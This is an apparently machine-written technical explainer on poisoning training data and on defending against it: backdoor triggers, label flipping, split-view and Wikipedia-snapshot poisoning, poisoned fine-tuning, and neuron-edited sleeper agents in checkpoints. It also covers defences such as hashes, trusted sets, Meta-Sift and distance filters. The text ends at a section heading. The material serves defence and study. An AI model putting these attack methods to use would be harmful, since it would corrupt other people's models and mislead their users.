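# Detecting poisoned training data and using generative adversarial networks to defend machine learning systems

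## Poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and GANs

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a machine learning model. An attacker who can add or alter some of the training examples may be able to lower the model's accuracy or plant behaviour that stays hidden until the attacker triggers it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that a developer trains against each other to produce artificial data resembling real data. "Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the networks, not to an attack. Researchers introduced GANs in 2014 and have since tried using them to find poisoned examples in training sets and to clean adversarial inputs before they reach a model.

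Poisoning predates deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks outside the laboratory are harder to mount because the attacker needs some control over training, but a few are on record. Two of these targeted systems that kept learning from material strangers could supply. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users poisoned it in less than 24 hours.

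### What training does with a labelled image

In supervised learning, a developer gives the training algorithm labeled examples. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and tested each on 2,000 further pictures. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so in training the model receives 784 brightness values and a label from 0 to 9. The best classifier, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), got 94.75% of the test pictures right.

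Training has no step that checks whether a label is correct. A picture of a 7 labeled 1 changes the model's parameters just as a correctly labeled one does, and so does a picture with an unnoticed mark in the corner.

### Poisoning the digits

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. Khan and Abusaqer used the simplest form, label flipping. They picked training pictures at random and gave each a random wrong label, leaving the pictures unchanged. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set. At a rate of 5% (400 of the 8,000 labels), logistic regression lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, and at 20% it lost about 7. The attack affects digits of every kind, so it is also an availability attack, which aims to lower accuracy in general.

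A backdoor leaves general accuracy more or less alone. The attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to some training pictures and gives them all the same label. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a small white square in one corner and labelled the stamped pictures 0. The model learns to connect the square with 0. Afterwards almost any digit bearing the square comes out as 0, while digits without it come out much as before. Their results on MNIST at a 5% poisoning rate were these:

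| Classifier | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy after backdoor poisoning | Stamped digits classified as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.80% | 100% |

With 2,000 test pictures, a difference of 0.05 percentage points is a single picture, so two of the three backdoored models are indistinguishable from clean ones on an ordinary test. The random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points even with 20% random label errors, but the backdoor still worked perfectly on it. The experiment was small, with one random seed and an easily visible trigger, but the same pattern held on a second collection of clothing pictures.

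In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples must have correct labels. The attacker might take a correctly labelled image of a 0 and alter it slightly, so that a person still sees a 0 but its features (the numbers a trained network computes internally to represent an input) resemble those of a particular 7. A network that learns to classify the altered image as a 0 may then classify that 7 as a 0 too. NIST gives the example of a malware-scanning service, where attackers can submit files but antivirus tools assign the labels.

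Clean-label backdoor attacks, in which poisoned samples keep their correct labels, are harder to carry out than dirty-label ones. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on a backdoor defence, describes them as stealthier but less successful, and NIST notes that they typically need more poisoned samples. Defenders cannot rely much on this difficulty, though. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) covers clean-label attacks from 2023 that succeeded at very small poisoning rates with limited knowledge of the data. It advises defenders to look for anomalies in features or in the course of training, because checking the labels will not reveal these attacks.

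These attacks differ along two lines that are easy to run together: what the attacker changes, and what the attacker wants. On the first, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, separate attacks on labels, attacks on inputs and attacks on both, and place most backdoors in the last group. On the second, *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives the aims in symbols. Let $f$ be the model that comes out of training on the poisoned set, $L$ the loss, and $(x, y)$ an ordinary input with its true label. An availability attacker wants the average loss on ordinary inputs,

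$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(x),\,y)],$$

to be high. A backdoor attacker wants

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(x \oplus T),\,y_{\text{target}})]$$

to be low, where $x \oplus T$ is the input with the trigger $T$ added and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the label the attacker has chosen. Nothing in the backdoor expression protects ordinary accuracy, but the attacker has reason to protect it anyway, since a model that fails its tests is unlikely to reach deployment.

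Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a street-sign classifier that misreads one particular stop sign as a speed limit but gets nearly everything else right. The same survey found availability attacks on deep networks rather impractical, because the clean-label versions that worked assumed control of a large part of the training set. Availability attacks are also the easiest to notice, because they lower ordinary performance figures. Backdoors and targeted attacks are therefore the harder problem for anyone screening data. A small number of poisoned documents can be enough to attack a language model, as the section on training text explains.

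### Inputs altered after training

An attacker who cannot alter the training set may still control the finished model's inputs. For the digit classifier, this means changing the pixels of a 7 by amounts too small for a person to notice until the model outputs 1. Inspecting the training set will not prevent this attack, because it can work even on a model trained on clean data. Real attackers can use cruder methods than researchers do. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found that 100 of them were adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

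Backdoors involve both moments, since the attacker alters training examples to implant the behaviour and later inputs to set it off. One might expect a model that withstands altered inputs to ignore a trigger as well. The usual way to build such a model is adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in B(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i).$$

For each of the $n$ training inputs $x_i$, with label $y_i$, the algorithm searches a set $B(x_i)$ of permitted altered versions for the version $x_i'$ with the highest loss $\ell$. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on that version.

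Training a network to resist adversarial examples does not reliably protect it against backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as their robustness to adversarial examples rose. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that much depends on which alterations the training permits. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. When training allowed each pixel to change by up to 12 steps on a 255-step scale, accuracy fell to about 80% and a backdoor triggered by a small patch still worked every time. Training on images whose pixels had shifted position cut that backdoor's success rate to about 3%, with accuracy near 84%. This method did poorly against a trigger blended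 faintly across the whole image, where training with small changes in pixel values worked better.

Adversarial training does sometimes protect against backdoors. In the experiments in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), it held the backdoor success rate to between 0 and 5%, compared with 100% under ordinary training. It apparently works when the alterations allowed in training suit the trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot ensure this, and should treat adversarial inputs and backdoor poisoning as needing separate defences.

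### How a GAN works

The generator, $G$, turns random numbers into an artificial example, such as 784 brightness values that form a digit. The discriminator, $D$, receives an example and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the example is real. Training alternates between them. One update makes the discriminator better at separating real pictures from the generator's, the next makes the generator's pictures score higher, and so on for many thousands of rounds. The standard objective is

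$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Here $x$ is a real example from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, $z$ is a list of random numbers from a simple distribution $p_z$, $G(z)$ is the artificial example that the generator makes from $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The discriminator's updates push $V$ up and the generator's push it down. If the discriminator gives every real digit 0.9 and every artificial one 0.1, then $V = 2\log 0.9$, or about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than give every example 0.5, $V$ falls to $2\log 0.5$, or about −1.39.

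That second case is the ideal end of training, at which the artificial data match the real data. Ian Goodfellow's lecture notes, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), derive the best possible discriminator for any given generator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{model}}$ is the distribution of the generator's output. This matters to anyone who hopes to use a discriminator as a detector of poison. Its output compares real data with one generator's imitations, and a poisoned picture is neither. If training reached its ideal end, the output would be one half for everything and would separate nothing. The derivation also assumes that both distributions are above zero everywhere. Where they are not, training never visits the point and the discriminator's behaviour there is undefined, and a poisoned example may well lie in such a place.

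The user of a plain GAN cannot choose which digit it generates. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) added this control by feeding a label $y$ to both networks, so that $D(x)$ becomes $D(x \mid y)$ and $G(z)$ becomes $G(z \mid y)$ in the objective above. Their conditional GAN generated MNIST digits of the requested class. They presented it as a proof of concept, and by their own measure of fit it did worse than the unconditional GAN. A defender can use a conditional GAN to generate examples of a 7 and compare them with a training picture labelled 7. Attackers can use GANs too, and Zhao and colleagues describe GANs that generate poison resembling legitimate data.

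### Unstable training and mode collapse

Most neural networks learn by gradually reducing a single loss. A GAN has two losses, and a step that lowers one can raise the other. Goodfellow's notes illustrate this with a game in which one player picks a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but if both players follow their gradients in very small steps, $x$ and $y$ circle that point indefinitely and never reach it. Real GANs often oscillate in a similar way, and no general guarantee of convergence rules this out. For GANs built from neural networks, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual training methods as practical methods that do not guarantee an exact solution.

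Mode collapse is the most common harmful result. The generator covers only part of the data, producing, for example, convincing 1s and 7s but no 4s, or only 7s without a crossbar. In the worst case, according to *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), it produces a single sample over and over. Goodfellow's notes describe complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. His explanation is that training is meant to find the generator that does best against the strongest discriminator, but in practice the updates can behave as though the order were reversed, with the generator responding to one fixed discriminator. The generator then does best by turning every $z$ into the one picture that this discriminator rates most real. The discriminator learns to reject that picture, the generator moves to another, and the cycle repeats. If partial collapse has left out crossed 7s,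 a defence that flags anything unlike the generator's output as possible poison would also flag legitimate crossed 7s.

One widely used remedy changes what the discriminator computes. When a discriminator separates real from artificial examples too well, its output flattens and gives the generator almost no gradient to follow. The Wasserstein GAN replaces it with a critic, whose output is a score with no upper or lower limit, and uses the objective

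$$\min_G \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}[D(\tilde{x})],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is an artificial example. With the best critic, the gap between the two averages equals the Wasserstein distance, informally the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if work is mass times distance moved. The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains only 1-Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. Without that limit the critic could widen the gap simply by multiplying its scores.

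Early versions enforced the limit by clipping the critic's parameters to a narrow range, which tended to produce overly simple critics. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, added a gradient penalty to the critic's loss instead:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\right].$$

The point $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and an artificial one. The penalty grows as the critic's slope there (the length of its gradient) moves further from 1. The penalty's weight is $\lambda$, which was set to 10.

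Gulrajani and colleagues then trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small photographs, using both the gradient penalty and the standard GAN method. With the gradient penalty, 189 designs produced pictures that scored above 5.0 on an automatic measure of quality and variety, compared with 42 for the standard GAN. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the range of designs to show their method working. The result is good evidence that the gradient penalty makes training easier, but a defender would still have to check whether the generator covers all of the data.

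### Four measures

Papers on poisoning report some or all of these fractions.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Triggered inputs that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class | All triggered inputs |
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly | All unaltered test inputs |
| Detection rate | Poisoned training points that the defence flags | All poisoned training points |
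| False positive rate | Clean training points that the defence flags | All clean training points |

To measure the attack success rate, Khan and Abusaqer stamped only test digits that were not already 0. With ten equally common classes, including the real 0s would give even a perfect, clean model a success rate of 10%.

A defence's attack success rate means little without its clean accuracy. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues measured an average success rate of 97.24% and clean accuracy of 94.41% with no defence. Their combined form of adversarial training reduced the success rate to 2.44%, but also reduced clean accuracy to 81.60%. Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on what the model is for. Screening involves a similar trade-off between catching poisoned examples and keeping clean ones. If a filter examines 400 poisoned digits and 7,600 clean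 ones, and flags 360 of the poisoned digits and 380 of the clean ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is only 5%, yet more than half of the digits it flags are clean. The section on thresholds discusses this problem, which worsens at lower poisoning rates.

### Before, during and after training

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* sorts defences into six families across three stages. Before training, a defender can remove suspicious points from the data. During training, the defender can change the algorithm so that no small group of points has much influence. After training, the defender can inspect the model for signs of a backdoor, reconstruct the trigger, repair the model, or filter incoming inputs.

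The choice of defense usually depends on what the defender controls. Screening requires the training data, robust training requires control of the training run, and repair requires the model's parameters. Several methods at every stage also require a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the defender has good reason to believe are clean. A company that gives its data to an outside contractor and receives a finished model cannot rely on screening or robust training, because the contractor may have trained on other data. The company can test the model's accuracy on its own examples, but a model with a well-made backdoor will pass that test.

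## Choosing the threat to defend against and securing trusted data

### Who can write to the data

Before choosing a detector, a defender has to decide which attack to expect, which depends mostly on who could have written to the training data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, points out that an attacker doesn't need to break into a protected system. Placing corrupted material in a public dataset, a model-sharing site or a labelling pipeline that the defender will use later may be enough.

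The attacker can also be a customer. Some AI companies sell fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues treat malicious fine-tuning as a separate threat from imperfect data curation. They found that OpenAI's GPT models remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on poisoned data despite moderation systems. A company selling this service cannot rely on the customer's account of where the data came from.

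Who controls the labels determines which checks can work. A contractor who labels the defender's photographs can mislabel them but cannot add a trigger. Someone who submits files for the defender's staff to label is limited to clean-label attacks, unless they can replace a file after it has been labelled. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, simulated this kind of replacement on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The attacker could not edit captions, but could choose useful ones and replace their images. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

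The defender also needs a rough upper limit on how many points an attacker could add. Measuring this as a share of the whole dataset can be misleading, because the poisoned points may be concentrated in one class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. If an attacker relabels a total of 2,500 images from nine of the classes as the tenth, only 5% of the dataset is poisoned, but a third of the images in the tenth class are.

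The table matches common situations to the defences that remain possible.

| Situation | What the attacker can change | Defences that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor labels the defender's images | Labels | Second labelling of a sample, screening by label and loss, robust training |
| Users submit files, which the defender labels | Inputs | Limits on each user, screening by features, robust training |
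| The defender downloads captioned images from a public list | Images, and sometimes captions | Hashes, limits on each website, screening, robust training |
| The defender downloads a finished model | Data, training and parameters | Inspection and repair of the model, filtering of inputs |
| The defender can only send queries to someone else's model | Data, training and parameters | Tests of the model's outputs, filtering of inputs |

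### Provenance, hashes and snapshots

Some controls work without any detector. Provenance is the record of where each training example came from, when it arrived and who has handled it since. In May 2025 the NSA, a US intelligence agency, and its partners recommended provenance tracking, digital signatures and secure storage for AI data. Provenance does not reveal poison, but it makes other findings more useful. If a filter flags 20 images that all came from one website, the defender can remove everything else from that site. Hershkovitz argues that government agencies should require these records while a dataset is being built, not only when a model is about to enter service.

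A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Hashes matter for web data because many large image datasets are only lists of addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

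For $60 a year at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset that Carlini and colleagues examined. They bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for evidence that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

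To prevent split-view poisoning, the maintainer computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ and publishes it with the address. A user who later downloads $x_i'$ keeps it only if

$$H(x_i') = h_i.$$

The maintainer has to compute the hash when collecting the image, not when releasing the dataset. COYO-700M, another image collection, took nearly a year to assemble. On the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

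Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who enforced the check would have lost 62% of the surviving images. Websites had probably resized or re-encoded many of the images that failed. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

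A hash is also useless if nobody checks it. Two older face datasets included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the popular download scripts ignored them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes, and the most widely used download tool added an option to verify them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a similar failure in four major coding agents, which fetched plugins by a recorded hash but never verified that the code they received matched it.

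Even a verified hash shows only that the file has not changed since the maintainer first saw it. If the file was already poisoned at that point, the hash will still match.

A snapshot, a copy of the data fixed at one moment, has the same weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps any bad edit that was live when the page was copied. In 2022 Wikipedia copied its pages in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before a page was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, and a median of 8.2% across other languages, assuming Wikipedia did not limit or ban the accounts involved.

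They proposed two remedies. One is to copy pages in random order over a longer period. If editors need an average time $\Delta$ to catch a bad edit and the copying lasts for a time $T$, the protected share of articles is roughly

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}.$$

With $\Delta$ at 2.5 hours and $T$ at 24, that is about 90%. The other remedy is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, this would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% after five minutes. Both remedies depend on an editor noticing the problem, so they are less effective for rarely visited pages and languages with few moderators, and they do not stop an edit that looks correct to a person.

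Limiting how much data each contributor can supply restricts the size of an attack. If no account may supply more than 0.1% of the data, an attacker with five accounts can poison at most 0.5%. That may still be enough for a backdoor, and an attacker can open more accounts, but the limit helps the defender estimate how much poisoned data to plan for. For web data, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a captioned image only if it appears on many different websites. This makes an attack harder, but it also discards legitimate images that appear only once.

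### Poisoned web pages and poisoned models in 2026

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to help corrupt AI training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project supplies links that owners can hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to follow. The links lead to code containing logic errors and other bugs. An unnamed source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

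Hashes offer no protection here, because the material is already poisoned when a crawler first collects it. Provenance and limits on each website are more useful, since the links must appear on identifiable pages. It is unclear how much harm the project has done. Landymore left open how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that these companies filter and review data long before training.

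In November 2026 Microsoft described a threat to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code for a developer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses attacks on post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a general model to particular work. Poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer, which is known as remote code execution.

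A checkpoint can also carry hidden behaviour that did not come from poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant such behaviour in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the parameters. Malware scanning is still worthwhile because a model file can carry malicious code, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor contains no such code for a scanner to find. A digital signature shows who published a checkpoint and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the publisher's training data were clean.

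### Why detectors need a trusted set

Most detectors need a trusted set of clean examples. Some compare each suspect point with this set, while others use it to reconstruct a trigger or retrain a poisoned model. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five defences perform when poisoned points get into the trusted set.

| Defence and measure | Trusted set | Result with a clean set | Poisoned points added | Result afterwards |
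|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: detection rate | 100 photographs | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which looks for backdoored models: AUC | 1,000 digits | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors: attack success rate | 1,000 traffic signs | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors: attack success rate | 1,000 traffic signs | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels: clean accuracy | 100 photographs | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

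AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, and 50% is no better than guessing. One bad image in 100 made the frequency detector almost useless, probably because it learned to treat the trigger as normal. MW-Net was much less sensitive, losing about 9 points of accuracy when a fifth of its trusted set was mislabelled. De-Pois, a GAN-based detector covered in a later section, also loses accuracy when its trusted set is small or contaminated.

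A trusted set drawn at random from suspect data may contain poisoned examples. If 1% of the data are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of being clean ($0.99^{100}$), and a sample of 1,000 has almost no chance. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a sample of 1,000 would be clean about 90% of the time, but the defender does not know the rate.

Human inspection can catch wrong labels but is much less reliable when only the image has been altered. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional data labellers and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The labellers caught about 92% of the images with flipped labels and 89% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label. They missed more than 86% of those where the attack had altered only the image, which is close to guessing. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and people might do better with larger ones.

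The safest trusted set is therefore one that the attacker had no chance to tamper with. A defender can photograph or record new examples, or use an archived copy of the data from before outsiders could contribute. Two people should label each example independently. The set can be small, as the table suggests, but it should cover every class and its ordinary variations, or a detector may mistake unusual clean examples for poison. The defender should store the set separately, with hashes, and should not add points to it only because a detector passed them.

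### How Meta-Sift selects a clean subset

Some defenders have only suspect data. Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift for this case. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean examples will do badly on poisoned ones, because their labels or contents do not fit what it has learned. Let $D$ be the whole dataset, $B$ the part that might be clean, $L$ the loss and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Meta-Sift looks for the split that solves

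$$\max_{B} \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta^*(B), z), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z).$$

The expression on the right represents training a model on $B$. The one on the left represents choosing $B$ to maximize this model's loss on the data outside $B$. $B$ must contain at least half of the data, with equal numbers from each class.

Trying every split would take far too long. Meta-Sift instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, where a high weight means that the example probably belongs in $B$. A small network computes the weight from the example's loss. The procedure runs as follows:

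1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass, counting every example equally.
2. Take a small batch and make a trial update to the classifier, counting each example according to its weight.
3. Measure the trial classifier's losses and use them to adjust the weighting network. To save time, this calculation uses only some of the classifier's layers.
4. Update the actual classifier with the new weights. Repeat from step 2 until every batch has had a turn.
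5. Run the whole process several times with different random seeds. Zeng and colleagues generally used five runs, each producing a classifier and a weighting network.
6. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur each image, and compute its weight with each of the five pairs. Average the weights and keep the highest-scoring images in each class.

The last step works because a clean image tends to keep a high weight when its appearance changes slightly. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift could select about 5,170 images before selecting a poisoned one. This number fell to 1,550 with a single run instead of five, and to 280 without the random changes.

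In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Zeng and colleagues had Meta-Sift choose 1,000 images under each of 12 attacks. It selected no poisoned images and took about 500 seconds. The five older methods compared often did worse than random selection. Against one clean-label backdoor, one of these methods chose 100 images from the attacked class, and all were poisoned. Meta-Sift also made no errors on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three ten-class samples of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

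The selected images worked well as trusted sets. On traffic signs with a simple patch trigger, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate from 97.43% to 10.65% using Meta-Sift's selection, and to 12.58% using images known to be clean. With images chosen at random from the poisoned data, the rate stayed at 96.55%.

Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and added noise to disguise their poisoned images. Meta-Sift still chose 1,000 clean images each time, but the disguise ruined one of the three attacks, cutting its success rate from 100% to below 10%, which weakens this evidence. The test with the patch backdoor is more convincing because that attack still succeeded about 90% of the time when disguised. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a practical attack could evade Meta-Sift. Results from independent researchers are in the section on testing defences.

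Meta-Sift also depends on clean examples outnumbering poisoned ones in every class. It worked when 40% of the attacked class was poisoned. At 50% it failed, and its selections contained between 24% and 63% as much poison as random ones. In a dataset with small classes, an attacker can reach that point with few poisoned examples. The celebrity collection has 12,454 pictures of 83 people, or about 150 each. Adding 150 poisoned pictures of one person would poison half of that class but only 1.2% of the dataset. Limits on contributors should therefore apply within each class as well as to the whole dataset.

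## Screening data by distance, label and loss

The simplest way to use a trusted set is to measure how far each suspect point lies from it. The defender can do this with pixel values, word counts or the columns of a table, without training a deep network on the suspect data. With most filters of this kind, the defender scores every point, discards those that score above a cut-off (discussed below), and trains on the rest. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, sorts these filters by what the defender has to trust: every label, a small clean set, or nothing. It notes that doing without assumptions has significant drawbacks.

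### Distance from trusted examples

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, proposed a filter for systems that regularly retrain on newly collected data. One version works like this:

1. Divide the trusted set by class.
2. For each trusted point, measure the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same class.
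3. Take a high percentile of these distances, such as the 99th, as the cut-off for that class.
4. When a new point arrives with the label 7, measure the distance to its fifth-nearest trusted 7. Discard the point if the distance exceeds the cut-off.

Paudice and colleagues tested the filter on linear classifiers, adding one poisoned point for every five clean ones. On spam emails, the poison raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter lowered it to 11.4%. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the error rose from 3.7% to 39.1% without the filter and to 7.0% with it.

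Those attacks were designed to do the most damage without regard to detection, so the poisoned points lay far from the real data. Flipped labels are harder to find by distance because the inputs are genuine. When the attacker flipped spam labels at random, the filter reduced the error only from 18.0% to 14.9%.

### Sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters that need only the centroid of each class, which is the average of its points. The sphere filter keeps a point $x$ with label $y$ if

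$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2 \le r_y,$$

and the slab filter keeps it if

$$|\langle x - \mu_y,\; \mu_y - \mu_{-y} \rangle| \le s_y.$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the centroid of the labelled class, $\mu_{-y}$ is the centroid of the other class, and $r_y$ and $s_y$ are cut-offs. The sphere filter measures the point's ordinary distance from the centroid of its labelled class. The slab filter measures how far the point lies from that centroid along the line between the two centroids, multiplied by the distance between them. It ignores every other direction, on the assumption that most directions have little to do with telling the classes apart.

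### The neighbour vote

A wrong label often differs from the labels of nearby points. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used this to correct labels instead of discarding points. For each training point, their algorithm finds the $k$ nearest other points. If at least a fraction $\eta$ of them share one label, the algorithm gives the point that label. The defender sets $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1 and uses a small trusted set to choose $k$.

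They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples from each of three datasets and let an attacker flip the most damaging 20% of the labels. The error rose 2.8-fold on breast cancer records, sixfold on digits and 4.5-fold on spam. With the vote, the error stayed close to its clean level on the cancer records and spam, and was slightly above it on the digits. The vote also reduced accuracy slightly when there was no attack, probably because it relabelled some genuine points where the classes overlap.

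A nearest-neighbour vote can work against clean-label poison if the defender measures distances between a network's features instead of between pixels. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) removes points whose labels differ from the most common label among their $k$ nearest neighbours. It recommends setting $k$ to more than twice the number of poisoned points so that the poison can never form a majority. But *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a paper on a clean-label attack, found that most poisoned points passed the filter when they outnumbered the examples of the target's true class. The filter stopped the attack completely only when $k$ was above 150, and it then discarded more than 70 examples, 45 of them clean.

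### A worked example

Suppose two measurements describe each picture of a 1 or a 7. The trusted 1s are at (1,1), (1,3), (3,1) and (3,3), so their centroid is (2,2). The trusted 7s are at (7,1), (7,3), (9,1) and (9,3), so their centroid is (8,2).

The defender sets each cut-off above the trusted points' own scores. Each trusted point is 2.83 from its third-nearest neighbour in its class, so the limit for that distance is 3. Each is 1.41 from its class centroid, so the sphere's radius is 2.5. Each has a slab score of 6, so the slab's limit is 12. The vote uses the three nearest trusted points, regardless of class.

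Three new points arrive, all with the label 1:

| New point | Third-nearest trusted 1 (limit 3) | Sphere (limit 2.5) | Slab (limit 12) | Vote of three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled 7 at (7,2) | 6.08, flagged | 5.00, flagged | 30, flagged | 7, 7, 7, flagged |
| Distant point at (1,8) | 7.00, flagged | 6.08, flagged | 6, passes | 1, 1, 1, passes |
| Poisoned point at (3.5,2) | 2.69, passes | 1.50, passes | 9, passes | 1, 1, 1, passes |

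For the mislabelled 7, the sphere score is $\sqrt{(7-2)^2 + (2-2)^2} = 5$. The slab score is the horizontal distance, also 5, multiplied by the distance between the centroids, which gives $5 \times 6 = 30$. The distant point passes the slab filter because nearly all of its displacement is vertical, and it passes the vote because the nearest trusted points, though far away, are all 1s.

The attacker has put the poisoned point on the side of the 1s that faces the 7s. If a classifier assigns each picture to the nearer centroid and trains on the eight trusted points plus this one, the centroid of the 1s moves from 2 to 2.3 on the horizontal axis, and the boundary between the classes moves from 5 to 5.15. Four such points would move the boundary to about 5.38. But the slab filter rejects any added 1 to the right of 4, so an attacker who can add only 1s can never pull their centroid past 4. Even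 with that centroid at 4, all four trusted 7s would still be closer to their own.

### The certified bound of 2017

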